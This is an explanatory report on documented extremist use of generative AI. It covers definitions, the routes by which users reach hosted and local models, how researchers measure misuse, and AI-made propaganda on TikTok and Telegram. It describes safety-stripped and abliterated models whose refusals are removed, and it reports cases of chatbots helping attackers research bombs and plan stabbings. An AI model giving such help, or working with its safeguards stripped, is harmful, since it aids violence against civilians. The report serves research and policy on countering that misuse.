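# Documented extremist use of generative AI and what developer duties can reach

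## What counts as extremist use of AI, and how do people reach a model?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video in response to a request, usually typed in ordinary language. It relies on a model, which is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a developer has adjusted by training on a huge body of existing material. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a policy brief for the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), Saltman and Gilmour (2025) trace everyday public use of such models to the arrival of ChatGPT in 2022.

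People who support political or religious violence also use generative AI. *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* (Neves, 2026) lists translation, propaganda, attack planning and misinformation among the purposes for which Salafi-jihadists, neo-Nazis and others have adopted it. The options for preventing this depend heavily on where the model runs. A company that runs a model on its own servers can read a request, refuse it and close the account, but no company sees the requests a user makes to a copy downloaded onto a laptop.

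### Terrorism, violent extremism and extremist use

Terrorism has no universally agreed definition. The legal scholar Ben Saul found more than a hundred definitions across treaties, national laws and academic works, according to *Defining terrorism* (Castillo, 2026), a guide for the Inter-Parliamentary Union. Saul identifies four elements that most of them share: actual or threatened violence; civilians or other non-combatants as the target; a political, ideological or religious purpose; and an intention to intimidate a population or coerce a government or international organisation. Castillo proposes a definition based on these elements and leaves out property damage, economic disruption and cyber interference, arguing that broad definitions have let governments treat dissent as terrorism.

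Violent extremism is a wider and looser term than terrorism. It covers people who promote, fund or encourage violence for a cause as well as those who commit it, and fewer governments have defined it. The map in GIFCT's *Defining Terrorism and Violent Extremism* compares 82 official definitions, and only 18 of them concern violent extremism. GIFCT, which technology companies set up in 2017 to keep terrorists off their platforms, does not rely on a single definition. Its members use a mix of definitions, government lists of designated organisations, and behaviour such as glorifying an attack.

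Extremist use of AI means the use of generative AI by people or groups who support or carry out ideologically motivated violence. (Baele, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, uses the shorter term "AI extremism".) The definition depends on the user, not the output. It includes an al-Qaeda supporter who has a chatbot translate a sermon, even if the sermon contains nothing violent, but excludes a novelist who asks for a villain's speech or a researcher who is testing a chatbot's refusals.

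This is difficult for companies, because they see the request and have to guess about the person making it. Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026), in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, point out that many moderation systems look for obvious names and slogans, or for a narrow set of harms such as weapons, attack planning and direct incitement. Much extremist material made with AI does not meet those criteria.

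### The border with violence that has no clear ideology

The word "ideologically" causes most of the trouble in that definition. Some recent attackers wanted notoriety, or simply wanted to hurt people, and left little sign of a political or religious aim. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) is a monitoring organisation, meaning a body outside the AI companies that collects and analyses extremist material or cases. ISD's *Terror without ideology?* (2025) defines nihilistic violence as violence that lacks an ideological motive and springs from a misanthropic view of the world. ISD separates it from extremism on four points:

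- the attackers are not trying to change society
- their groups form around shared grievance and misanthropy, without a claim to supremacy over some out-group
- they want emotional release or standing among their peers more than any political effect
- they pick targets that are vulnerable or personally familiar

ISD attributes eight deaths in 2024 to four school shootings with likely links to the True Crime Community, an online fandom devoted to mass killers. That was double the number of deaths from extremist violence in the United States that year.

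In spring 2025, US federal law enforcement introduced the label "nihilistic violent extremism" for people who commit crimes "in furtherance of political, social, or religious goals", out of hatred of society and a desire to bring about its collapse. In Just Security's *Setting the Record Straight on Nihilistic Violence*, ISD analysts object that the definition requires a goal, though the people it is meant to describe are distinguished by having none. They add that hatred of society describes white supremacists and jihadists equally well, and that the desire for collapse is accelerationism, a strategy of hastening society's breakdown that several ideological movements already share. Clifford (2026), in *'Nihilistic Violent Extremism' Isn't a Thing*, calls the label an oxymoron and wants to retire it.

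Clifford and ISD agree that ideology does not drive the members of 764, an online network that extorts and abuses minors. They disagree about No Lives Matter, a violent group with ties to 764. ISD finds misanthropy and encouragement to violence in the group's publications, but a complete absence of ideological motivation. Clifford classifies the group as neo-Nazi accelerationist and notes that in 2024 it publicly repudiated 764 for not following that doctrine closely enough. That repudiation is hard to reconcile with a complete absence of ideological motivation. Still, as ISD argues, groups of this kind borrow extremist symbols for their look, so a manifesto full of neo-Nazi language doesn't prove that ideology motivates the group.

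The argument is partly political. Lawfare reports that some scholars and journalists complain that the official label distracts from white supremacist terrorism. An article in Just Security calls criticism of the label overstated, since the FBI's director was already describing cases that were "more about the violence than the ideology" in April 2021. An older academic dispute also underlies the argument. *Sacred violence*, a study on the British government's website, describes a large body of scholars who think ideology matters little on the path to terrorism, either because it does not cause the act or because terrorists do not understand the ideas they profess. The study itself argues that ideology distinguishes terrorism from other violent crime.

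Anyone counting extremist use of AI should probably include cases of violence without a clear ideology but label them separately. A chatbot receives much the same request whatever the motive, so excluding these cases would discard useful evidence about safeguards. Labelling them separately avoids overstating what extremist movements are doing with AI.

### Four groups of actors

*Artificial Intelligence, Violent Extremism and Nihilistic Violence*, a 2026 report from the VOX-Pol Institute and the Christchurch Call Foundation, is the broadest recent comparison of actors. VOX-Pol's *Upcoming Webinar* (2026), the notice for the report's launch, names four categories.

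Salafi-jihadists are militant Sunni Muslims who claim to restore the practice of the earliest Muslims and treat armed struggle as a religious duty. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State are their best-known organisations. The violent extreme right includes neo-Nazis, white supremacists and accelerationists. Incels ("involuntary celibates") are mostly young men in online communities that blame women for members' lack of sexual relationships. Most never attack anyone, but the report pairs them with violent misogyny because some endorse or commit violence against women.

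The fourth category covers networks associated with nihilistic violence and what researchers call hybrid threats. ISD's *Hybrid Extremism and Nihilistic Violence* describes a hybrid landscape in which online surroundings radicalise people more than any specific ideology does. Some of this category therefore falls outside extremist use in the strict sense. VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) includes it for comparison, explaining that the same AI capability can have very different uses and risks from one group to the next.

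### Five access routes

An access route is the way a user reaches a model. The first two of the five below lead to a developer's own model on a hosted service, where the model runs on a company's servers and the company can see requests, refuse them and close accounts. The other three start from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. On the third route, a company other than the developer offers the model as a hosted service. On the fourth and fifth, the user runs a local model, a copy on the user's own hardware.

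The fifth route differs from the fourth because somebody has altered the copy. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples. People do it for many innocent reasons, such as teaching a model legal vocabulary, but it can also weaken a model's refusals. A safety-stripped model is one altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. One technique for doing this is called abliteration.

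| Access route | Who can see the request? | Who can refuse it? | Who can close the account? | Who can report the user? | Who can withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developer's own app | Developer | Developer, through the model's training and filters on the server | Developer | Developer | Developer, for all users at once |
| 2. Another company's app, built on a developer's model | App company; usually the developer as well | Either company | App company, for one user; developer, for the whole app | App company; the developer often does not know who the user is | Developer, for every app; app company, for its own |
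| 3. Open-weight model on a third party's servers | Host | Host, through filters; the model's own refusals also apply if they are intact | Host | Host | Host, for its own copy only |
| 4. Unaltered local model | Only the user | No company; the model's trained refusals still work | Nobody: there is no account | No company | Nobody, once the user has a copy |
| 5. Fine-tuned or safety-stripped local model | Only the user | No company; trained refusals may be weak or gone | Nobody: there is no account | No company | Nobody, once the user has a copy |

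The distinctions between these routes are not always clear. On the second route, what the developer can see depends on the contract, and some business customers negotiate terms under which the developer keeps no lasting record of requests. On the third route, a customer can instead rent a bare server and install the model themselves. The hosting company then knows who is paying and how much computing power they use, but does not ordinarily read their requests, so for most purposes this resembles running a model locally, except that there is a billing record. A site that offers weights for download can remove a file, which stops new downloads from that site but leaves existing copies working.

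The column on refusals depends partly on which safeguards (measures meant to stop harmful use) are included when someone downloads a model's weights. Saltman and Gilmour distinguish prompt filtering, which checks a request before the model receives it, from guardrails inside the model, which shape its answer in light of the conversation so far. A filter is separate software on a company's server, so it isn't part of the download. Refusals trained into the weights are, so an unaltered local model will still refuse some requests even when nobody is monitoring it, but users can remove those refusals. Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026) reports that when Tech Against Terrorism, another monitoring organisation, tested models with extremist requests, those with their safeguards removed complied almost every time.

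The table shows who can act, but those who can act do not always do so. A company may not tell the police even when its safety team recommends it, as Windeler and Rice note of one hosted service in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*

### One leaflet on two routes

Suppose a residents' association wants to translate a leaflet about a street clean-up from English into Polish.

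On the first route, a volunteer signs in to the developer's app, which links an email address or phone number to the requests that follow. The app sends the leaflet to the company's servers, where a filter may check it. The model translates it into Polish, and the servers send the translation back. The company now holds the leaflet, the translation, the time and the account name, typically for as long as its retention rules and the user's settings allow. If a later request from the same account triggered an alert, staff could find the leaflet in the account's history.

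On the fourth route, the volunteer downloaded an open-weight model some months ago. The download site may have logged that visit, and this is the last record any outsider is likely to hold. The volunteer can paste the leaflet into a program on the laptop and get a translation in seconds, without an internet connection. The program may save the conversation to the disk, but the volunteer can delete it. Someone who later seized the laptop might find the model and perhaps the text. No company took part in the translation, so none has a record of it to hand over.

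If the association were instead a branch of an extremist group and the leaflet an equally mild invitation to a talk, the translation step would be identical. On the first route, the company may be able to work out who is asking from the account's other requests. On the fourth, outsiders have only the finished leaflet, and Polish text does not normally reveal which model translated it, or whether a person did. If the group posts the leaflet online, the social media platform can delete the post and ban the account, but it cannot see how the text was produced. Czerwinsky and Macdonald accordingly address AI developers and content-hosting services separately in their recommendations.

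### Binding duties, voluntary commitments and terms of use

Three kinds of rule bear on these companies, and people often run them together.

A binding developer duty is a legal obligation on those who build, release or run AI models to assess, prevent, detect, report or label harmful use. A regulator or court can penalise a company that fails to meet it. The law can place such a duty on any company in the table, but requiring a developer to report users achieves little when people run its model on their own computers.

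A voluntary commitment is a public promise, such as the Christchurch Call. CADE's *Violent extremism* describes the Call as a voluntary global pledge to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online, which the leaders of New Zealand and France launched after the 2019 mosque shootings in Christchurch. OpenAI and Anthropic joined in 2023, according to Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* (2023). A company that breaks such a promise risks embarrassment and perhaps exclusion from future discussions, but generally not a fine. Most of the rules so far have been voluntary. Saltman and Gilmour reviewed 13 AI governance frameworks in April 2025 and classed 11 as voluntary and two as regulatory.

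Terms of use are a contract between a company and its users. The company writes them and can change them, they mainly restrict the user, and the usual penalty for breaking them is a closed account. They can overlap with the other two kinds of rule. For example, GIFCT membership is voluntary but open only to companies whose policies explicitly prohibit terrorist or violent extremist activity, so a company that chooses to join must ban its users from that activity by contract.

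Developers of open-weight models often include similar prohibitions in the licence that comes with the download. A licence has some force against a company that hosts the model publicly, since the developer can see the service and object. A private user on the fourth or fifth route can ignore it with little risk, because the developer cannot detect the breach and has no account to close.

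## How do researchers find extremist use of AI, and what do they miss?

Researchers infer how extremists use AI from five kinds of evidence: archives of collected propaganda, incident trackers, police and court records, interviews with former members, and AI companies' own reports of misuse. Nobody has a random sample, and each kind of evidence captures some uses more than others, so counts from different kinds are rarely comparable.

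### Archives of collected propaganda

Monitoring organisations find the channels, forums and websites where extremists share material, and save what appears there. Tech Against Terrorism's *Transparency Report* (2022) describes one example, a database that collects material in real time from verified terrorist channels on messaging platforms and apps.

An archive is good evidence that an item exists and of where and when somebody posted it, but weaker evidence of who made it. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, attributes most of the AI-made Islamic State material to the group's supporters, not its official accounts. An archive also cannot show whether a poster or video persuaded anyone.

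Analysts find only what appears in the channels they watch, so an archive can grow because an organisation has hired more staff, even if extremists post no more than before. Tech Against Terrorism calls international efforts "fragmented, under-resourced". Its first analysis of AI-made propaganda covered 5,000 items, which its report *Terrorist Use of Generative AI* describes as a fraction of what was available online. It is hard to say whether 5,000 is a lot without knowing how much other propaganda the same channels carried. Wells cites one analysis that gives a proportion. It found that AI-made content featured in around 2% of posts on X by a range of British far-right groups and personalities between January and May 2025.

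Generative AI also makes extremist material harder to count. Tech Against Terrorism warns that an extremist could turn a single image into thousands of slightly different versions, which an archive might log as one item or as thousands. Automated matching may not group these versions together. It relies on hashes, which are digital fingerprints of files. Cryptographic hashes match only exact copies, while perceptual hashes can also match altered ones but may fail if the image has changed enough.

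### Deciding whether AI made an item

To count an item as extremist use of AI, researchers first have to decide that AI made it. Sometimes the person who posted it mentions the tool. Otherwise analysts look for oddities, such as garbled lettering or an unnatural voice. Such clues are scarcest in text, and they become rarer as models improve. They can also mislead, because clumsy human editing can look like AI.

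Some developers add a watermark, a hidden signal that software can look for later. Google told Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, that its Gemini chatbot puts a watermark called SynthID into images and text. In an image, one model alters the pixels and another looks for the alteration, which Google designed to survive filters, colour changes and compression. In text, the system slightly shifts the model's probability of picking each word, and a checker compares the resulting pattern with the one expected from watermarked text.

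A positive result suggests that Google's AI made at least part of an item. A negative result is weak evidence that AI wasn't used, since the item could come from another developer's model or from a local model with no watermark. Outside researchers also need access to the checker. In the answers that eSafety (2025) published, Google described only limited access. Business customers could check for their own watermarks, and Google Search users had some additional features.

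Archives therefore probably undercount AI-written text and translation. They are more reliable for images and video, though even there an analyst may be guessing.

### Incident trackers

A tracker is a running list of events, compiled largely from news reports and other public records. Tech Against Terrorism keeps the one most relevant to violence. On 1 July 2026, its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reported that the tracker listed more than 30 public cases of terrorism, violent extremism or "mass violence" in which the attacker or plotter had used AI as an "operational assistant". The organisation linked these cases, which involved at least 11 AI tools, to more than 70 deaths.

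Neither that announcement nor the article by the organisation's director, Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, sets out rules for including a case, but their wording gives some idea of what counts. "Public" excludes cases known only to police or companies. "Operational assistant" appears to exclude propaganda, unless it formed part of a plot. Hadley writes of "a real plot or attack", so a plot that police stopped can count. "Mass violence" includes attackers without a clear ideology, so the total covers more than extremist use.

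The organisation does not specify how much help makes a chatbot an operational assistant, what evidence it requires, or what makes a death "linked". A case in which a court examined the chat logs could therefore count the same as one based on a single sentence from the police.

The November 2025 bombing in New Delhi shows why a death linked to AI was not necessarily caused by it. Tech Against Terrorism found that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the explosion at the Red Fort, according to *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026). Everyone killed in such an attack could count as a linked death because the attackers had consulted a chatbot. To show that AI caused those deaths, an investigator would also need evidence that the cell used something the chatbot gave it, and that without this help the attack would have failed or killed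 fewer people.

In September 2025, Wells judged that no public case appeared to show AI giving attackers a capability they would have struggled to get elsewhere. Hadley argues that critics are wrong to look for a single decisive disclosure, because over a long exchange a chatbot can also sharpen someone's reasons for choosing a target or talk them out of hesitating. That is plausible, but such influence is even harder to demonstrate, and death counts do not measure it. Death counts also depend heavily on a few attacks, since one successful bombing can kill more people than a dozen small incidents.

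Trackers built from news coverage can present a link between chatbot use and an attack as a cause. *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026) is an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. According to its AI-generated summary, chatbots supplied information "directly facilitating terrorist activities and resulting in deaths and material damage". A notice on the entry warns readers not to report it as the OECD's official view, but people can easily quote the summary without the notice.

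Trackers also differ in scope. The AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from the public, lists Islamic State's AI-made news videos as an incident. The reports filed under that incident include SITE Intelligence Group's *Extremist Movements are Thriving as AI Tech Proliferates* (2024). Tech Against Terrorism's tracker would probably leave those videos out, given its stated scope.

### Police and court records

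Court records are the best evidence of what a particular person asked a chatbot and when. Police who seize a phone may recover entire conversations, with dates and exact wording, and can compare them with the owner's purchases, messages and movements. If the case goes to trial, the defence can challenge the police's interpretation. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* reports, for example, that Finnish court records showed a 16-year-old had used ChatGPT to research a stabbing attack.

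Early in a case, researchers often have much less evidence. Police arrested a teenager in Montreal in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack with an extremist motive. They allege that the suspect used AI "in the potential planning of an attack", but ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* notes that the details are not yet public. In New York, the suspect himself claimed to have "used AI" to help make a device that he allegedly threw onto subway tracks in 2025. A suspect's claim might be accurate, or it might be a boast or an excuse.

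Hadley calls arrests and prosecutions a lagging indicator. They reflect conduct from months or years earlier, and only in cases that led to a charge. An attacker who dies is unlikely to be tried, which leaves researchers with whatever the police decide to release. Police will also miss any AI use if they never check a suspect's chatbot history.

A rise in cases is hard to interpret. Wells predicted that AI would feature more often in terrorism investigations simply because more people were using chatbots, often in place of a search engine. If a fifth of young adults used chatbots one year and half did the next, investigators would find chatbot histories on more than twice as many phones, even if chatbots had become no more useful to attackers. To show that AI was making attacks more likely or more deadly, researchers would need to compare attackers with other people of the same age, or with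 attackers from before chatbots existed.

Repetition can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The court records, a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, news stories about that report, Wells's article and an essay by Windeler and Rice all refer to the same Finnish stabbing. Wells is not sure that it was terrorism.

### Interviews with former members

Interviews can reveal routine uses that never appear in public channels or court cases, such as drafting messages or fixing equipment. Researchers can also ask about things a chat log does not show, including who in the group decided to use AI, whether its advice worked, and why members stopped using it. The main example concerns Boko Haram, the jihadist group in north-eastern Nigeria. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes the group as having integrated AI into combat and daily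 operations.

Researchers can learn of a case through interviews only if a former member can be found, agrees to talk and knows about the AI use. People who leave a group may differ from those who stay. Former members may exaggerate the group's abilities, play down their own part, or repeat what they heard from others. They may not know which model they used, or whether it ran on a company's servers or on a phone. Interviews are therefore better evidence that a practice existed than of how common it was. Independent accounts from several people who describe the same practice are more convincing than one person's account, and a device or document that matches them is stronger evidence still.

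### Companies' own misuse reports

A company's report usually begins when a filter flags a request or a user complains. Staff investigate the account, and the company decides whether to publish anything. The company can see requests that the model refused and users who never went on to attack anyone, which outsiders mostly can't.

Outsiders generally have to rely on the company's account for the rest. A company's wish to advertise its vigilance or avoid publicising a failure can affect which cases it releases. Few companies count cases under a common category, and GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, finds little or no integrated assessment of terrorist use of frontier models in existing government and industry frameworks. Each company also sees only its own services. Google told eSafety that it does not share details of accounts banned over terrorist material with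 other service providers, so a person who moves between three chatbots could appear in three companies' records without anyone noticing the connection.

Important cases may stay out of the public record for months. In June 2025, before the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada, OpenAI banned an account belonging to the suspect. The attack had no clear ideology. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) reports that the shooter created a second account after the ban. The family of a wounded girl is now suing OpenAI, alleging that it had "specific knowledge" of the planning. The lawsuit may make internal records public, but the allegation is not proof of what OpenAI knew.

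### What Google told the Australian regulator

A regulator can require figures that companies might not volunteer. In March 2024, eSafety sent legal notices to Google, Meta, WhatsApp, X, Telegram and Reddit, asking how they dealt with terrorist and violent extremist material. But X challenged its notice before a tribunal, so eSafety published no answers from it, and Telegram answered five months late.

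In March 2025, eSafety announced that Google had received 258 user reports of suspected AI-made terrorist or violent extremist material, and 86 of suspected AI-made child sexual abuse material. Google's answers about Gemini covered 1 April 2023 to 29 February 2024. Google could not confirm how many of the reports were correct.

Google pointed out in May 2025 that its staff had reviewed the 258 complaints under a policy on dangerous content in general. eSafety's *Addendum to transparency report and key findings* (2025) therefore describes the category as including terrorist material but broader than it. The number of complaints about terrorism could be anything from zero to 258. The AI Incident Database holds a copy of a news story without this correction, which describes all 258 as complaints about terrorist or violent extremist content.

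Google may have given no separate figure because Gemini's complaint system had no tag specific to terrorism. A user who pressed the thumbs-down button could tag an answer as "Offensive/unsafe", "Not factually correct" or "Other", or could use a separate form for legal complaints.

A complaint proves only that a user objected to an answer, not that the answer contained terrorist material, that the user was an extremist or that anyone published the result. Google told eSafety that flagging on YouTube is "highly susceptible to abuse and manipulation", and that it removed fewer than 2% of the more than 32 million videos flagged in the six months to September 2021. That rate does not apply to Gemini, because on YouTube strangers flag one another's videos.

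Normally, only the person who prompts Gemini sees its answer. An extremist who got the desired poster or translation has no reason to complain. Complaints are more likely to come from people who were testing the chatbot or got an unexpected answer. Many of the 258 reports may therefore have had nothing to do with terrorism, and most successful extremist use may never have been reported.

Counts of what Google's own systems caught would be more informative than the figure of 258, which covers only user reports. Google said that it automatically screened both requests and answers, and that human reviewers checked suspicious answers from a sample. That figure is also old, and as of November 2026, eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices* listed no later report on terrorist material.

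### Uses that leave little or no trace

Public channels mainly show propaganda, because extremists want people to see it. Seized phones mainly show planning, because police tend to seize them from people they suspect of violence. Company reports cover only hosted services. Someone who translates internal documents on a local model and never attracts police attention may appear in none of these records.

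Missed cases of this kind would make the hosted share of extremist use look larger than it is, though nobody knows by how much. The hidden share is not necessarily large. Wells suggests that many extremists find their existing methods good enough, and those who do want AI can start using a hosted chatbot in a minute or two.

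## What propaganda have extremists made, translated and illustrated with AI?

Most of the AI-made propaganda that researchers have described is images and video, partly because AI-written text is hard to recognise. In the first counts in 2023, the examples were mainly posters and memes in extremists' own channels. By 2026, much of the material was short video on TikTok, where people with no link to an extremist group could come across it.

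### The first counts

Tech Against Terrorism published the first systematic count in November 2023. In *Early Terrorist Adoption of Generative AI*, it reported that it had archived more than 5,000 AI-generated items from terrorist and violent extremist spaces. In one example, a pro-al-Qaeda outlet designed posters around pictures that were very probably AI-made. A channel on a messaging app shared racist and pro-Nazi images, allegedly made with an ordinary app from Google's Play Store. A group offering technical support to Islamic State followers published a guide to using ChatGPT without compromising their security. The organisation called all this "tentative experimentation".

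Accounts of the 5,000 items differ on what the number means. DailyAI's *New report reveals how generative AI is being harnessed by terrorists* (2023) described them as a small fraction of the terrorist and violent extremist content that analysts identify in a year, which suggests that AI accounted for little of what extremists were posting. Axios, however, reported that extremists were creating about 5,000 such items every week, which is probably a garbled version of the archive total. In 2024, Tech Against Terrorism's *OpenAI Report Highlights Need to Tackle Disinformation Actors* gave a new total of more than 20,000, which extremists would have produced in a month at the rate Axios reported.

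The rise from 5,000 to 20,000 items may partly reflect more searching. It also doesn't measure how many people were involved, because one channel devoted to AI images could supply thousands of items.

Two smaller studies for GNET each looked at a particular movement. One coded 286 AI-made or AI-enhanced items from pro-Islamic State accounts on platforms including Instagram and Pinterest. The other, published in January 2025, examined which uses of AI were most popular in white supremacist channels on the messaging app Telegram. The researcher searched each channel for AI terms to confirm that it contained relevant posts, so the sample can show which AI tactics are more common, but not how many white supremacist channels don't use AI.

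In October 2025, Blasiak's *Malicious Use of AI and the Race to Respond* judged that most extremist uses of AI were still exploratory. In June 2026, Neves still attributed the most sophisticated and scalable AI-enabled harms to cybercriminals. The clearest change since 2023 is in video. None of Tech Against Terrorism's early examples was a video, while nearly all the detailed studies from 2026 concern apps that turn a photograph or a written request into one.

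### How four groups use the same capability

In their 2026 report for the VOX-Pol Institute and the Christchurch Call Foundation, Czerwinsky and Macdonald found that all four categories of actor used AI to create and edit images and video, but for different purposes.

Salafi-jihadist material mostly left out gore, which can trigger a platform's security systems, and human faces, which Salafi teaching forbids depicting. Supporters instead made symbolic images of lions, lion cubs and horses that recalled catchphrases from official Islamic State propaganda. They usually added a nasheed (a religious chant) or another cue so that followers would understand the reference. Other images showed masked fighters, armed horsemen and pickup trucks, or people at prayer. Some supporters hid propaganda inside pictures that looked innocent at first glance.

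Such images are very hard to stop as they are generated, because a request for a picture of a lion looks the same whoever sends it, and the user can add the chant and slogan later in another program.

Extreme-right users drew more on popular culture. Some of their images blended Christian and Nazi symbols, and others turned Holocaust denial or antisemitic conspiracy theories into memes. One common type made mass murderers look harmless, such as by showing the Christchurch attacker on a child's pink bicycle or other right-wing terrorists on a dance floor or in the crowd at a sports match. These pictures typically had the number of people the attacker had murdered printed over them. Some received many thousands of engagements on platforms such as TikTok. Czerwinsky and Macdonald argue that such banal scenes make viewers less sensitive to extreme violence and are harder for technology companies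 to detect.

A filter that looks for Nazi symbols would catch little of this propaganda. In *Re-generating hate*, Crichton and Torres (2026) had commercial image models re-create far-right images from Telegram and X. The models often removed the most explicit markers but preserved the underlying bias or expressed it in another form. The piece is short and draws on two episodes, the Dublin riots of 2023 and the Southport unrest of 2024, so it is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

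Crude AI-made memes were also widespread in nihilistic communities. *Close to the Edge*, by the network analysis company Graphika, gives more detail on two overlapping online subcultures that the company watched between November 2025 and April 2026. One consisted of the violent parts of the True Crime Community. The other was the "Edgesphere", a loose collection of groups whose members disguise cruelty, and sometimes serious crime, as ironic humour.

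Graphika had previously seen these communities share animated pictures of killers dancing beside a death toll. The newer videos were lifelike and more elaborate. Users re-staged school shootings as children's games, gave the killers endearing habits, and invented romances between them. Some mocked victims of murder and sexual abuse. Graphika doesn't say how many videos it collected, but it reports that the romance videos regularly gained thousands of views and likes.

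Most of this material celebrates violence without a clear ideology, but some of it borrows from extremist movements. One set of videos turned killers and public figures into blond "Aryans" so that they could enter a mythical underground kingdom, and dressed some of them in Nazi uniforms. Another set promoted 764, the network that extorts and abuses minors. Graphika found that the people making the 764 videos did not consider themselves members, and the network did not consider them members either. A group's name or logo in an AI video is therefore poor evidence that the group made it.

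The evidence on incels is the thinnest. Graphika counts some incel communities as part of the Edgesphere and describes videos in which a murdered girl blames herself in incel slang. The slang shows incel influence, but the people who posted the videos may not have been incels.

Czerwinsky and Macdonald conclude that developers should test models against the habits of particular movements. VOX-Pol summarises their argument as a warning that "one-size-fits-all" safety evaluations "will miss the mark". The evidence on images supports this, since an evaluator would learn little about a lion image with a chant added afterwards from a test built around neo-Nazi memes. But evaluators would also have to keep such tests up to date, because a movement's habits can change quickly. Some jihadist supporters, for example, have already abandoned the rule about faces.

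### "Slop Jihad" on TikTok

ISD's *Generation ‘Slop Jihad’* (2026) reports on a six-month study of jihadist "slop", or low-quality content made partly or wholly with AI. The researchers found 150 such videos from 71 TikTok accounts, with more than 5.4 million views in total, and limited amounts of this content on Instagram and Facebook.

These videos centre on the faces of jihadist attackers and ideologues, whom users inserted into formats that were already popular. Users placed them among the spectators at a football match, made them dance over the death toll of an attack, or redrew official propaganda as a cartoon. The most popular subject was the organiser of the 2019 Easter bombings in Sri Lanka, which killed 269 people. One video that showed him sitting beside the Christchurch attacker received 187,000 views.

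ISD sorted the producers into three types:

- "purists", who support Islamic State, al-Qaeda or a similar group and want its official material to reach new audiences
- supporters of "Total Christian Death", a part of the True Crime Community that celebrates jihadist attackers and mocks their victims, typically Christians
- "shitposters", who want attention and have no fixed attachment to any ideologue

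Only the purists clearly meet the definition of extremist use. Total Christian Death supporters are harder to classify because many present their trolling as revenge for attacks on Muslims. ISD considers the shitposters non-ideological. ISD doesn't divide the 150 videos or the 5.4 million views among the three types, so supporters of jihadist groups could account for much less than these totals.

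This mixture helps explain why ISD found so many faces while Czerwinsky and Macdonald found few. Many of the people who made the videos are not Salafis and have no religious reason to avoid faces. According to ISD, younger supporters of jihadist groups disregard the groups' instructions. Some groups have called the use of AI "an obligation" while asking supporters to use it responsibly. In ISD's *Extremists are using AI to build propaganda — and plan attacks* (2026), the researcher Moustafa Ayad says that Islamic State media have published guidelines on using AI for purposes ranging from memes and dance videos to compiling propaganda.

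The researchers found the accounts through keyword searches and TikTok's recommendations. This method is sensible for finding hidden material, but it cannot show what share of jihadist content on TikTok is AI-made. Videos averaged 36,000 views, but the numbers varied widely. One user's cartoon version of a real Islamic State execution video drew 3,970 views, while the same user's more playful battle scene drew over 34,500. All 71 accounts had disappeared by 8 September 2026, the day ISD published its findings.

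### Viggle AI and the dancing attackers

Many of the dance videos come from Viggle AI, a free app that animates a still picture using a dance template or another video as a guide. *An 'Ode to Violence'* (Lucini, 2026) found people using it on the extreme right, in the True Crime Community and in Salafi-jihadist circles. The app launched in March 2024 and had more than 40 million users within two years, so extremists and fans of killers are presumably a tiny minority.

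In all three settings, the videos typically showed an attacker dancing, often at the scene of the attack, with the death toll on screen. Most of the extreme-right examples showed the Christchurch attacker. In the jihadist examples, users animated the gunmen from the 2024 attack on Moscow's Crocus City Hall, among others. One user superimposed an Islamic State executioner on an official propaganda film, leaving the group's media logo visible.

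Viggle also has its own feed and search bar. Lucini found the videos by typing attackers' names and Islamic State keywords into the app, so the company was distributing this material as well as supplying the tool used to make it. The article shows that the practice spans ideologies, but not how common it is in any of the three settings, because Lucini gives no sample size or study period.

GNET reported in August 2026 that cartoon fruit and vegetables had become popular characters in AI-made videos, and that users drawn to violent and extremist content had adopted the format for TikTok.

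### German accounts at the edge of the definition

Some of the most careful monitoring covers people who may not support violence. ISD's *The use of generative AI by the German Far Right* (2025) examined 883 posts and found attacks on refugees, immigrants, climate activists and opposition parties, along with images of a strong Germany in need of rescue. Posts calling for "remigration", the mass deportation of ethnic minorities regardless of legal status, were among those with the most engagement. Alternative for Germany (AfD), a party with seats in parliament, produced some of the AI-made material that far-right users shared.

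Violence Prevention Network's *The Use of AI by Extremist Actors on Social Media* (2026) covers the second quarter of 2026 and describes three German-language or German-based Instagram accounts. A far-right account with 24,000 followers posts idealised pictures of blond mothers and strong men, and an online shop sells some of the images as stickers. An Islamist account with just over 1,600 followers publishes long animated films about heroic resistance to the state. A conspiracist account with more than 410,000 followers uses AI-made diagrams to explain the false claim that aircraft are spraying the population with chemicals.

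Of these accounts, the one with the largest audience has the weakest connection to violence. Violence Prevention Network, a German deradicalisation organisation, doesn't report that any of the three accounts called for attacks, and it presumes, without proof, that AI made the images. Follower counts also measure the popularity of the whole account, not of its AI-made posts. These accounts are useful evidence of how AI helps illustrate an ideology, but including their followers in a total for extremist use would greatly inflate it.

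### Text, transcription and translation

AI models can write propaganda as easily as they can illustrate it, but the evidence that extremists use them for writing is much weaker. In 2023, users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, customised Meta's LLaMA language model to make an antisemitic chatbot. Tech Against Terrorism wrote in 2024 that it had seen terrorists and violent extremists use generative AI to create content automatically from simple prompts and to spread it further. Nobody knows how much of today's extremist writing comes from a model.

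Translation may matter because it lets a movement reuse speeches and manifestos it already has. In the most specific documented case, from Tech Against Terrorism's 2023 work, an Islamic State supporter shared a message from the group's leaders, originally released by its official media, and said that an open-source AI tool had produced the transcript and the translation. Tech Against Terrorism doesn't name the tool or the languages, and the supporter's claim is the only evidence that AI was used.

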